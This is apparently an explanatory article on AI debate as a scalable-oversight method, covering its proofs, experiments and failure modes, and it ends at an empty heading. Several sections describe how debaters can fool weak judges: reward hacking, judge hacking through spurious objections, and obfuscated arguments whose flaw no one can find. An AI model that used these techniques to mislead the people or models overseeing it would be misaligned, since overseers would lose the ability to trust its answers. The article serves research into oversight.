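# When debate between AI systems finds truth and when it rewards persuasion

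## What AI debate is and what it would mean for it to find truth

In AI debate, two AI systems argue over a question before a weaker judge, and the judge decides which of them is right. The judge may be a person or a smaller AI model. Developers can use the verdict to pick an answer or as a reward for training the two systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a form of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems by less capable people or models. Proponents hope that a true position is easier to defend than a false one. But the debaters are rewarded for convincing the judge, which they can do without being right. Experiments since 2018 have had mixed results, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

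### Answers that the evaluator cannot check

Developers shape a language model's behaviour largely through reward. The model produces answers, an evaluator scores them, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that scored well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the scoring, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another AI model does. Both methods need an evaluator that can recognise a good answer.

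Irving and colleagues rank tasks by whether people can perform them, or at least judge the results. A person can sort photographs, and so can show a system how to do it. Hardly anyone could steer a robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. In the hardest tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the evaluator to notice, so the reward goes to whatever looks right. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn that RLHF may only teach a model to sound truthful if the people scoring it cannot tell true outputs from false ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker model's scores. After a while the reward kept rising as the share of correct answers fell, which researchers call reward hacking.

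In a debate, a critic challenges each answer to help a judge evaluate it. A judge who would never find the flaw in a long proof may well recognise it once the critic points to the line. The critic can be wrong too, so the other side replies, and the exchange continues until the dispute is narrow enough for the judge to settle.

### One debate, from question to reward

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Two debaters see the question and each state an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. They then take turns making short statements. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, or when the debate reaches a fixed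 limit. The judge then names a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the debater who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints that is far too large to show, so the debaters follow a single path through it, each choosing the reply that most damages the opponent's case. A debater who switches answers loses. If Alice had said "no, Hawaii" on her second turn, Bob should win, because Bali had already beaten Alaska. An amateur can compare two professional Go players in a similar way, by watching one game and seeing who wins. Irving and colleagues support this comparison with results from complexity theory, which assume a judge that makes no mistakes.

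Training requires a numerical verdict. In Kenton and colleagues' version, a single model plays both parts. As Alice, it receives a mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes out a solution. As Bob, it reads the solution and writes a short critique. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, reads the problem, solution and critique, then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25, and the training algorithm adjusts the shared model on both scores. Over many problems, this should make the model better at writing solutions that the weaker model accepts despite the critique, and critiques that persuade it to reject a solution.

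### The image experiment of 2018

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that they had trained to recognise a digit from six lit pixels chosen at random, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. One player started by naming the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing lit pixels, up to six in all, to support their claims, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits the pixels supported more strongly.

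The accompanying web post, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes a game in which two players debate what digit an image shows. The image is of a 5. The dishonest player reveals pixels along the bottom curve, where a 5 resembles a 6. The honest player then reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and the judge decides the digit is a 5.

With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time over the whole test set, even though Irving and colleagues let the liar try all nine false digits on each image and counted the liar as the winner if any one succeeded. With four pixels, the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time, and the honest player won 85.2% of the time in debate. Much of the honest player's success depended on making the liar commit to one digit before each debate. When the liar could win with any wrong guess, the honest player's win rate fell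 to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Its lowest win rate was 51.0%, with four pixels, no commitment and the honest player moving first.

The experiment shows that a judge can do much better on evidence picked by two opponents than on evidence picked at random, even when one opponent is trying to mislead it. The setting favored honesty, though, because neither player could misreport a pixel. The players were also not trained debaters; a search program with full access to the judge chose their moves. The judge's mistakes were scattered when it saw random pixels, but under debate they clustered on 8 and 9, because the liar's search had found the digits this judge was most likely to accept. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only lit pixels, while the best refutation of an 8 is a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

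### Lying, refuting and persuading

The proposal rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not others. Where it holds, a debater that lies will keep losing to an equally able opponent, so training should push it towards honesty. The hope is that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only its own.

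Lying may be harder than refuting a lie, because a lie has to fit all the facts around it and the refuter needs to find only one that it doesn't fit. "AI Safety via Debate" illustrates this with a game between people. Two debaters see a photograph that the judge can't see. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob has to claim that it shows a dog. Alice points to a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above and below the rectangle, and Bob has to invent something else to defend his claim. Each debater may reveal one pixel during the game, so Alice can wait until Bob makes a claim that a single pixel disproves. OpenAI's staff played the game informally and found that the honest side tended to win, but they ran no formal test.

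The opposite worry is that debate rewards persuasion rather than truth. A judge who could see the truth would not need a debate, so the judge can only reward the debater who is more convincing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, regard this as a fundamental tension in the method, since a persuasive argument may not be an honest one. Irving and colleagues raised the problem themselves, under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered giving both debaters an extra reward for honesty and decided that it would make matters worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty to put into the reward, and two debaters rewarded for agreeing could settle on the same consistent lie. They kept the debaters in competition because only the incentive to win leads each one to expose the other's falsehoods.

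Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's errors. Human judges are vulnerable to this as well as machin​e judges. A person who already believes a false statement may reject every premise of the argument against it, and Irving and colleagues list this belief bias first among their reasons to worry about debate. Whether the central claim holds therefore depends on the judge as well as the debaters, since one judge may reject a lie that another accepts.

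### Variants of the game and what they compare

In the original game, the debaters choose what to argue for, and both may choose the same answer. No one has to lie, which Irving and colleagues count as an advantage over courtrooms and debating contests. Most experiments instead use assigned-side debate, in which the researchers tell each debater which answer to defend, so one debater must defend a false answer. Michael and colleagues assigned sides so that every debate would have a true side and a false side, because they wanted to test whether a judge could tell them apart.

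To learn what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, as a worst-case version of RLHF, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right in only 50% of cases. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also test open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it chose itself. If it chooses correctly 80% of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 80% of the time. Debate can therefore beat consultancy with assigned answers by a wide margin and still be no more accurate than asking one good model for its answer.

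A third arrangement is proposer-critic debate, where one AI offers a solution, another criticises it, and the judge accepts or rejects the solution. It suits open-ended work because nobody has to supply a pair of answers beforehand. Studies differ on whether the critic can benefit from agreeing with the proposer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic can agree, and both can win. In the 2026 training set-up with Alice as proposer and Bob as critic, Bob's reward is whatever Alice fails to get, so he hurts his own score by confirming a correct solution, even if his instructions tell him to be an honest broker.

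The experiments also differ in what makes the judge weaker than the debaters. Some have an information gap, meaning that the debaters have seen evidence that the judge has not. The digit experiment was one of these. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that they were substituting "knows more" for "thinks better", since no system in 2018 could out-think its judge on a task worth testing. Michael and colleagues also used an information gap, with short stories that only the debaters could read and quote from. Other experiments have a capability gap, where the judge sees the same material as the debaters but reasons less well about it. Experiments with mathematics problems and computer code are usually of this kind.

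In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" The answer affects how a debater can help the judge. If the debaters have information the judge lacks, an honest debater can often settle the dispute by quoting the decisive passage. If they are instead more capable than the judge, there is no hidden passage to quote, and the judge has to follow an argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma, Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the disagreement until one inference is left. The judge may not know what the words in it mean, but may still be able to see that the conclusion follows from premises both sides accept.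 Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, and they asked whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. Experiments in which the debaters can read a story hidden from the judge do not answer that question.

### Two ways of being accurate

One reason to run a debate is to get an answer to a hard question. A person has two AI systems argue about it, reads the transcript and accepts the winner's answer. Success then means judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the verdict is correct, and the natural test is whether the judge is more accurate with the debate than without it.

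Irving and colleagues had something else in mind. For them debate was a way of training, and once training is over the system can stop after stating its answer, with no debate and no judge. What counts then is proposer accuracy, the share of cases in which the proposer's own answer is correct, whatever the judge says. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions early in its training and another 100 later on, by which time the critic has learned to condemn nearly everything in strong language:

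| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers by the proposer | 60 | 80 |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 25 | 18 |
| Correct verdicts in total | 75 | 58 |

In this invented example, proposer accuracy has risen from 60% to 80% while judge accuracy has fallen from 75% to 58%. The judge is now unreliable because it rejects half of the correct answers. But it also rejects 18 of the 20 wrong ones, so the proposer still has an incentive to be right, since correct answers earn more on average. Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they trained debaters on mathematics. As Kenton and colleagues (2026) summarise it, the proposer's accuracy increased as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Judge accuracy can also be high when proposer accuracy is low. If a proposer answered every question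 with obvious nonsense, the judge would be right every time because it could easily reject every answer.

Accuracy is also a flawed measure of a judge, because a judge who accepts every answer from a proposer that is right 90% of the time scores 90% without evaluating any of them. Elasky and colleagues therefore use a score that gives equal weight to performance on correct and on incorrect answers. They also point out that, in training, rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, whereas accepting a bad one reinforces flawed reasoning.

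### Two models from the courtroom

Courts relied on opposed advocates long before AI researchers did. Findley's *Adversarial Inquisitions* (2012) describes two kinds of legal procedure. In an adversarial procedure, such as the American one, the parties control the investigation and present the evidence, each trying to win, while the judge and jury listen passively and then decide. In an inquisitorial procedure, the continental European tradition, a neutral magistrate directs the investigation and develops the evidence, and the parties play a smaller part. Defenders of the adversarial model believe that two equal opponents will expose each other's falsehoods. Findley objects that the opponents in American criminal cases are seldom equal, since the prosecution has the crime scene, the laboratories and most of the money, and that both sides coach witnesses and hold back evidence.

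One alternative to debate is to use a single neutral AI investigator. Michael and colleagues object that such an investigator would already have to be motivated to seek the truth. Nobody knows how to give an AI system that motivation directly, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve. They add that the inequality between the parties is easier to fix in AI than in court, because the same model can argue both sides. Their argument is convincing against handing the inquiry to an AI that no one has reason to trust, but it does not rule out borrowing from the inquisitorial model in smaller ways. In their own experiment, for example, the judges questioned the debaters and decided when to stop.

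### The judge, the incentives and the rules

Whether a debate rewards truth or persuasion depends on the judge, the debaters' incentives, and the rules. It matters what the judge can see and whether its errors form a pattern that a debater could learn. The incentives depend partly on who chooses the sides and whether a critic can gain by admitting that an answer is right. The rules cover the order and length of speeches, commitments made in advance, and evidence that no one can fake.

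These factors interact, so a finding about one depends on the others. When the 2026 team led by Kenton made their judge even weaker, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round in which Alice could rebut the critique made up for the loss. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer ones. A cap of up to 150 words restored the balance but left Bob less room to explain a real mistake.

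## What can be proved when the judge makes no mistakes

Irving and colleagues backed their proposal with a theorem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. In the theorem, a simple computer program stands in for the human judge. The program never errs, but it has time to check only small steps. The debaters can compute anything. With their help, the judge can settle questions that are far too hard for it to settle alone. Later proofs reduce the computing power the honest debater needs and the amount the judge must read.

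### A weak judge and a tree of arguments

Complexity theorists consider a computation feasible if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³ for a question n symbols long. They call this polynomial time. Exponential growth is much faster. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is a 31-digit number.

Irving and colleagues let the judge be any program that runs in polynomial time, and ask which yes-or-no questions it can decide. On its own, it can decide those in the class P. If Alice can give it a hint, it can also decide those in NP, where a correct answer may be hard to find but is easy to check, like a completed sudoku. If Bob can then reply, the judge can decide still more questions, because Alice wins only if she can make a statement that keeps the judge on her side whatever Bob says. Each extra turn adds another "there is a statement"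 or "for every reply" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Solving them may take an exponential number of steps, since a computer can reuse its memory. One problem in PSPACE is working out who can force a win from a given Go position when the number of moves is limited.

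All the possible debates on one question form a tree, of which the judge sees a single path. Each fork is a debater's turn, each branch is something that debater could say, and each path ends with the judge's verdict. Working backwards from the verdicts shows who wins under optimal play, meaning that neither debater ever passes up a winning move. Alice is winning on her own turn if at least one branch leads to a position that she wins, and on Bob's turn only if every branch does. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which Alice, arguing for "yes", wins under optimal play exactly when the true answer is yes. The proof is short because textbooks already show that every PSPACE problem has this alternating form, and Irving and colleagues treat the "at least one" and "every" conditions as the turns of two debaters.

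### Checking a total of 1,024 entries

Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries and Alice says they add up to 51,300. The true total is 51,200. The judge can add two numbers and look up a single entry, but has no time to add up the whole ledger. Bob has added it up and disputes Alice's total.

Alice must now give a total for each half. She says that the first 512 entries come to 25,150 and the last 512 to 26,150. The judge checks that these figures add up to 51,300. Since the overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong. Here it is the second, which should be 26,050, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits those 512 entries into two groups of 256 and gives a total for each, and Bob again points to a wrong one. Each round halves the disputed part, so after ten rounds only one entry is left. Alice has committed herself to a value for it, say 143, but the judge opens the ledger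 and finds 43.

Alice can't avoid being caught by spreading the error. If she adds 50 to each half, both halves are wrong and Bob can challenge either. If her original total is correct, she can give the correct figure every time, and Bob's challenges lead to an entry that matches what she said. The judge learns who is right by doing ten additions and checking one ledger entry, instead of doing 1,023 additions. A ledger with a million entries would take twenty rounds.

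Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Alice states the count, Bob says which half of the range she has wrong, and after about n rounds the judge checks whether a single number is prime. When n is 300, the judge's work is still easy, but the debaters have to know the exact count for every range that comes up. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is a 46-digit number when n is 300. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

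Purely mathematical questions don't need two debaters. Another theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single untrusted AI could convince a weak judge of any true answer in PSPACE. But that theorem requires a precise mathematical definition of every step, and nobody has one for a human judgement such as whether a contract clause is fair. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the single-AI theorem fails when a computation consults a "black box" of this kind, whereas the debate theorem still holds. In a debate, Bob can point the judge to the one disputed clause, and a person can then read it.

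### Honest debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem is of limited use for training real systems, because an honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps to find its winning reply. Even if both debaters have the same realistic limit on computation, a dishonest debater may be able to quickly produce an argument that would take the honest one exponentially long to refute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

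*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore limits the computing power of only the honest debater, not the dishonest one. If the true answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, an honest Alice must get the judge to accept with a probability above one half. If it is no, an honest Bob must keep that probability below one half. Each must do this in polynomial time, against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must be efficient too, which is why the debate is "doubly" efficient. Ideally, the judge asks human raters the same number of questions however long the task becomes. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict the raters' answers, rather than consulting them.

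The simplest protocol is the ledger procedure applied to a computation. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point, Bob says which half has the error, and they continue until one step is left. A second protocol uses cross-examination, which lets the participants question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a task that takes T steps and S units of memory, with questions to raters of length l, the costs are as follows, leaving out constant factors:

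| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the computation | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Full record, one step checked | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Full record, uncertain human judgements | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The last row deals with disagreement among raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods, and estimates a 75% chance that a rater would see the flaw. If Bob thinks she is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge sends the study to several raters. Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 75%.

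This protocol also solves a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. When a process involves chance, Alice could choose a series of outcomes that are each plausible but together very unlikely. In the 2023 protocol, Alice and Bob each supply a random number at every step, and the fractional part of the sum determines the outcome, so neither can control it alone.

K measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in human judgement. If K is 2 and every probability is off by up to 0.01, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than 0.02. The judge saves work only when K is much smaller than the square root of T. When the conclusion is sensitive to small changes at every step, K can be as large as T, and the judge saves no work compared with checking everything.

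Limiting the honest debater also narrows the range of questions the theorems cover. They apply to work that a person could in principle verify by reading the whole record, but a very capable AI may reach conclusions for which no such record exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the approach to problems that break down into parts in a stable way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger guarantees for the same class of problems.

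### How much the judge has to read

Human attention is expensive, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of a debate the judge has to look at. They treat a question as a function f that turns n bits into a 0 or a 1. One debater argues for 0 and the other for 1, and they can write as much as they like. The judge reads one bit at a time, from either the question or the transcript, and can choose each bit in light of the earlier ones. The Debate Query Complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that is always enough for a correct verdict, as long as the honest debater plays optimally. The main theorem is:

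PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus an advice text of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the question. O(log n) means at most a constant times the logarithm of n. If an efficient debate can decide a problem, some judge can decide it by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

In the proof, the debaters carry out the judge's computation. Suppose an ordinary debate has a judge whose reasoning fits into a circuit of m logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. After the debate, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes down the number of a gate that she got wrong. A new judge reads that number, which takes log₂ m bits, and three more bits for the gate's output and two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, the new judge reads 23 bits in total.

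If all n bits of the question matter, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads ℓ bits can reach fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question takes only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. This is too optimistic, because 20 is the lower limit and leaves out the constant factor. If the original judge's circuit has n² gates, their formula gives 43 queries.

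Even 43 bits is very little to read, but the count doesn't measure how hard each check might be for a person. The theorem also again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the number of bits stays logarithmic without that assumption.

### A judge who runs out of patience

In the proofs so far, the honest debater always has time to show the judge the decisive point. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study what happens when there may not be enough time. In their model, called feature debate, the world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function of these features, which also lies between 0 and 1, where 1 can stand for "yes" and 0 for "no". Both debaters see the whole list. They name their answers at the same time,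 then take turns revealing N features each. Neither can misreport a feature, because the judge could check it and punish the lie. The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is and uses the revealed features to update the expected value of the function. The debater whose answer is closer to that value wins.

Kovařík and Carey measure a debate's quality by its error, the distance between the winning answer and the truth. They call a debate ε-truth promoting if optimal play keeps the error at or below ε in every possible world. When the answer depends on at most N features, the error is zero, since an honest debater can reveal all of them without help. With one more relevant feature, the error can reach its maximum of 1.

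A small example shows how a false answer can win. Suppose three features are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the question is whether all three are 1. The correct answer is yes, but the judge initially gives it a probability of 1/8. Each debater may reveal one feature. Alice, arguing for yes, reveals that the first feature is 1, which raises the judge's probability to 1/4. Bob, arguing for no, reveals an irrelevant fourth feature. The probability stays at 1/4, which is closer to 0 than to 1, so Bob wins without saying anything untrue. With two turns each, Alice could raise the probability to 1/2 and tie, and with three she could prove that the answer is yes.

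The judge's arithmetic is correct, but the judge overlooks what Bob's choice implies. If any of the three features had been 0, Bob would have revealed it and won outright, so his wasted turn proves that all three are 1. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their judge ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing what to reveal, whereas in many economic models of disclosure the judge can treat a party's silence as evidence against it.

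A rule that made Bob say which of the three features is 0 would also help Alice, because the judge could then look at that feature and catch him. In feature debate, players can only reveal raw facts and can't commit to claims about many facts at once. The ledger's total depends on 1,024 entries, so a feature debate might need 1,024 turns each to guarantee the right answer. Alice's subtotals, which are claims about many entries at once, cut this to ten rounds. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are probably critical to the success of debate.

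It is also hard to debate whether an odd number of features are 1. If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the judge's belief stays at one half until the last relevant feature is revealed. Bob can also stall by raising an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, so Alice has to use a turn to explain it away. A result that depends heavily on who speaks last is a warning sign. Kovařík and Carey show that in feature debate the worst-case error is at least half the gap between the judge's final beliefs under the two speaking orders.

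The model gives better results when the pieces of evidence are independent, like the answers of different people to a survey. Each piece then shifts the judge's log-odds by a fixed amount. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no", so 0 means an even chance.) Both debaters use their strongest evidence, the speaking order stops mattering, and there is a single best answer to give:

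final log-odds = starting log-odds + the N strongest pieces for yes − the N strongest pieces for no

The remaining error depends on the difference in total weight between the evidence each side has not yet presented. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, ten weak pieces of evidence favor yes by 0.5 each in log-odds, and two strong pieces favor no by 1.5 each. Together they give 5 − 3 = 2, or an 88% probability of yes. After two turns each, the judge has heard 1 − 3 = −2 and puts the probability at 12%. Alice, who argues for yes, needs seven turns before the judge thinks yes is more likely. Short debates of this kind favor a side with a few strong points over one with many weak ones.

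Kovařík and Carey also consider a judge with limited bandwidth, who can't take in a whole feature at once. The judge might learn which city a person lives in, for instance, but not the address. Each argument reveals one binary digit of one feature, starting with that feature's most significant digit. The debate can still get close to the truth if later features matter less. If the first feature can change the answer by at most L/2, the second by at most L/4, the third by at most L/8 and so on, the error after N rounds shrinks roughly as L/2^√N. After 100 rounds it is at most L/1024, even though most of the digits remain hidden.

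### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs assume a judge who gets every small step right, except in feature debate, where the judge misses what a debater's choice of evidence reveals. Being right nearly always isn't enough. Suppose the judge of the ledger misreads one entry in 1,024, and Alice knows which. She can include the misreading in her total and give true figures for everything else. Bob can only lead the judge to the misread entry, so Alice wins every time. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar problem in training. It constructs cases where debaters with a perfect judge need make only d mistakes while learning, but where k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, k wrong labels cause little more than k mistakes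 in the long run.

All of the proofs also assume optimal play. They show that the honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that training will find it. Debaters who already know exactly how the judge decides can work out the right answers, but real debaters have to learn both the judge's method and the answers from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues describe cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters do so after a fixed number of mistakes. The theorems also assume that an AI's main advantage over people will be computing power, but Lechner and colleagues think it is more likely to be knowledge that people lack.

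Debate over a yes-or-no question assumes that the debater defending the true answer tries to win and is good enough to do it. Chen and colleagues object that debate requires two equally able AI systems with the right incentives, one of them truthful, but when each side has a debater, one of them must be defending the truth. They also show that a judge can use a single untrusted AI if the answer would stay the same even when a small share of the human judgements were wrong, because the judge can then rely on spot checks. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by returning the AI to a saved state before each question, so that it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In their test, which used a digit classifier as the source of judgements, the checker needed a median of about 76 queries for computations that contained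 up to 67 million.

Finally, the question has to break down into parts that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that narrowing a dispute to a single consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, as they do in the ledger. They are unsure whether it works in general, because people often reason with concepts that nobody has formalized. If Alice claims that a policy is wise, she may not be able to split that claim into two smaller ones that the judge can add up.

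## What happens when flaws are hidden or the judge errs systematically

In the ledger debate, Bob could always point to a wrong half because he had added up the entries himself, and the judge read the disputed entry correctly. Real debaters may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Real judges also make mistakes, and a debater can exploit the ones it can predict.

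### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate rules by having people argue about physics problems before human judges. The judges had to reason carefully but know less physics than the debaters, so Barnes and Christiano accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. At first, dishonest debaters could dodge questions, or use an ambiguous word and settle on its meaning later. Barnes and Christiano closed these loopholes with new rules, such as requiring debaters to list explicit claims and having a teammate who had seen the debate only up to a disputed statement explain what it meant.

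Under the new rules, dishonest debaters could still use obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps, exactly one of which is false. Both debaters know that the answer is wrong, but neither knows which step is false. Bob can only pick a step at random, so he has a 1% chance of finding the error.

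Bob can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument. If the judge checks one step at random, it will hold up every time in a sound argument and 99% of the time in Alice's. A judge who started at even odds would then put the probability that the argument is sound at 50.25%. Ten successful checks would raise it only to 52.6%. Checking all 100 steps would show whether the argument is sound, but debate was supposed to spare the judge from reading the whole argument.

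Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose a false one. An argument must either be short enough to search for errors or still hold when a few of its steps are false. If a 100-step argument fails only when at least 30 steps are false, ten random checks of a failed argument will find a false step about 98% of the time.

Obfuscated arguments are easy to build in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Her first assertion is wrong if A is false, and her second is wrong if A is true, because F is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which assertion to attack. Alice can split each assertion again similarly with a new statement, and after seven rounds she has 128 claims, of which one is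 false. In a debate in ordinary language, she would choose relevant-sounding claims that are probably true if her answer is right and have about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example from cryptography. Alice says a number is prime, but it is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob would have to factor the number to say which claim is false, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

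Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge might not be fooled by the cryptographic version, since everyone knows that factoring is hard. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they could build a convincing obfuscated argument for every problem they had been studying. But they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence is largely their own failure to find a way to spot them.

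Some researchers had hoped that debate could verify any answer backed by a human-readable argument, however long, because the debaters would pick out the parts that mattered. They now think that an honest debater with limited computing power can establish little more than it could have checked in full. That limit excludes much of what experts know. A physicist who has solved many similar problems may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

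### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a form of debate in 2025 in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Three further researchers later found an error in the main theorem and helped to correct it, and the account here follows the corrected version of July 2026. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each of them is to be true, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

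1. Alice says whether the claim is true, and Bob gives a probability p that it is. A random draw then comes up "true" with probability p. Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. A random draw from these probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and this determines whether the original claim holds. Call the result v, which is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it doesn't.
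4. If Alice said "too low", she receives v − p, multiplied by the stake for the round. If she said "too high", she receives p − v, multiplied by the same stake. If she said "about right", she receives nothing. Her payoff can be negative, and Bob's is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, Bob's probability for it becomes the new p, and the debaters return to step 2. Once a claim is small enough for people to judge directly, their judgement supplies v.

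The last stake is 1, and each earlier stake is smaller than the next by a factor ρ, which the designers choose. If the debaters split claims d times, the first stake is 1/ρ^(d+1). The stakes rise so that Bob can't gain overall by lying. If he lies in an early round, he must later contradict either himself or the human judge, and by then Alice can win back more than she has lost.

Suppose Alice splits the false 100-step argument from earlier into all its steps at once. Bob gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and says that exactly one step is false, with every step equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 99% chance of being true. Alice picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 if the step is true, which happens 99 times in 100, and loses 0.99 if it is false. On average she gains nothing, and she would do no better by saying "too high". She also misses the opening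 reward, which she could have had by admitting that her conclusion was false.

Alice would profit if she secretly knew which step was false, since Bob's 99% would then be badly wrong for that step. The theorem deals with this by letting Bob use Alice's own strategy to work out his probabilities. Whatever strategy she adopts, some Bob who needs only moderately more computation than she does can hold her to

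average payoff ≤ (share of her answers that are right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. An honest Alice with a suitable argument can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. Her best policy is therefore to be right almost every time. In practice, she would have to split an argument into a few pieces at a time, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of pieces in each split.

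### Arguments with no room for error

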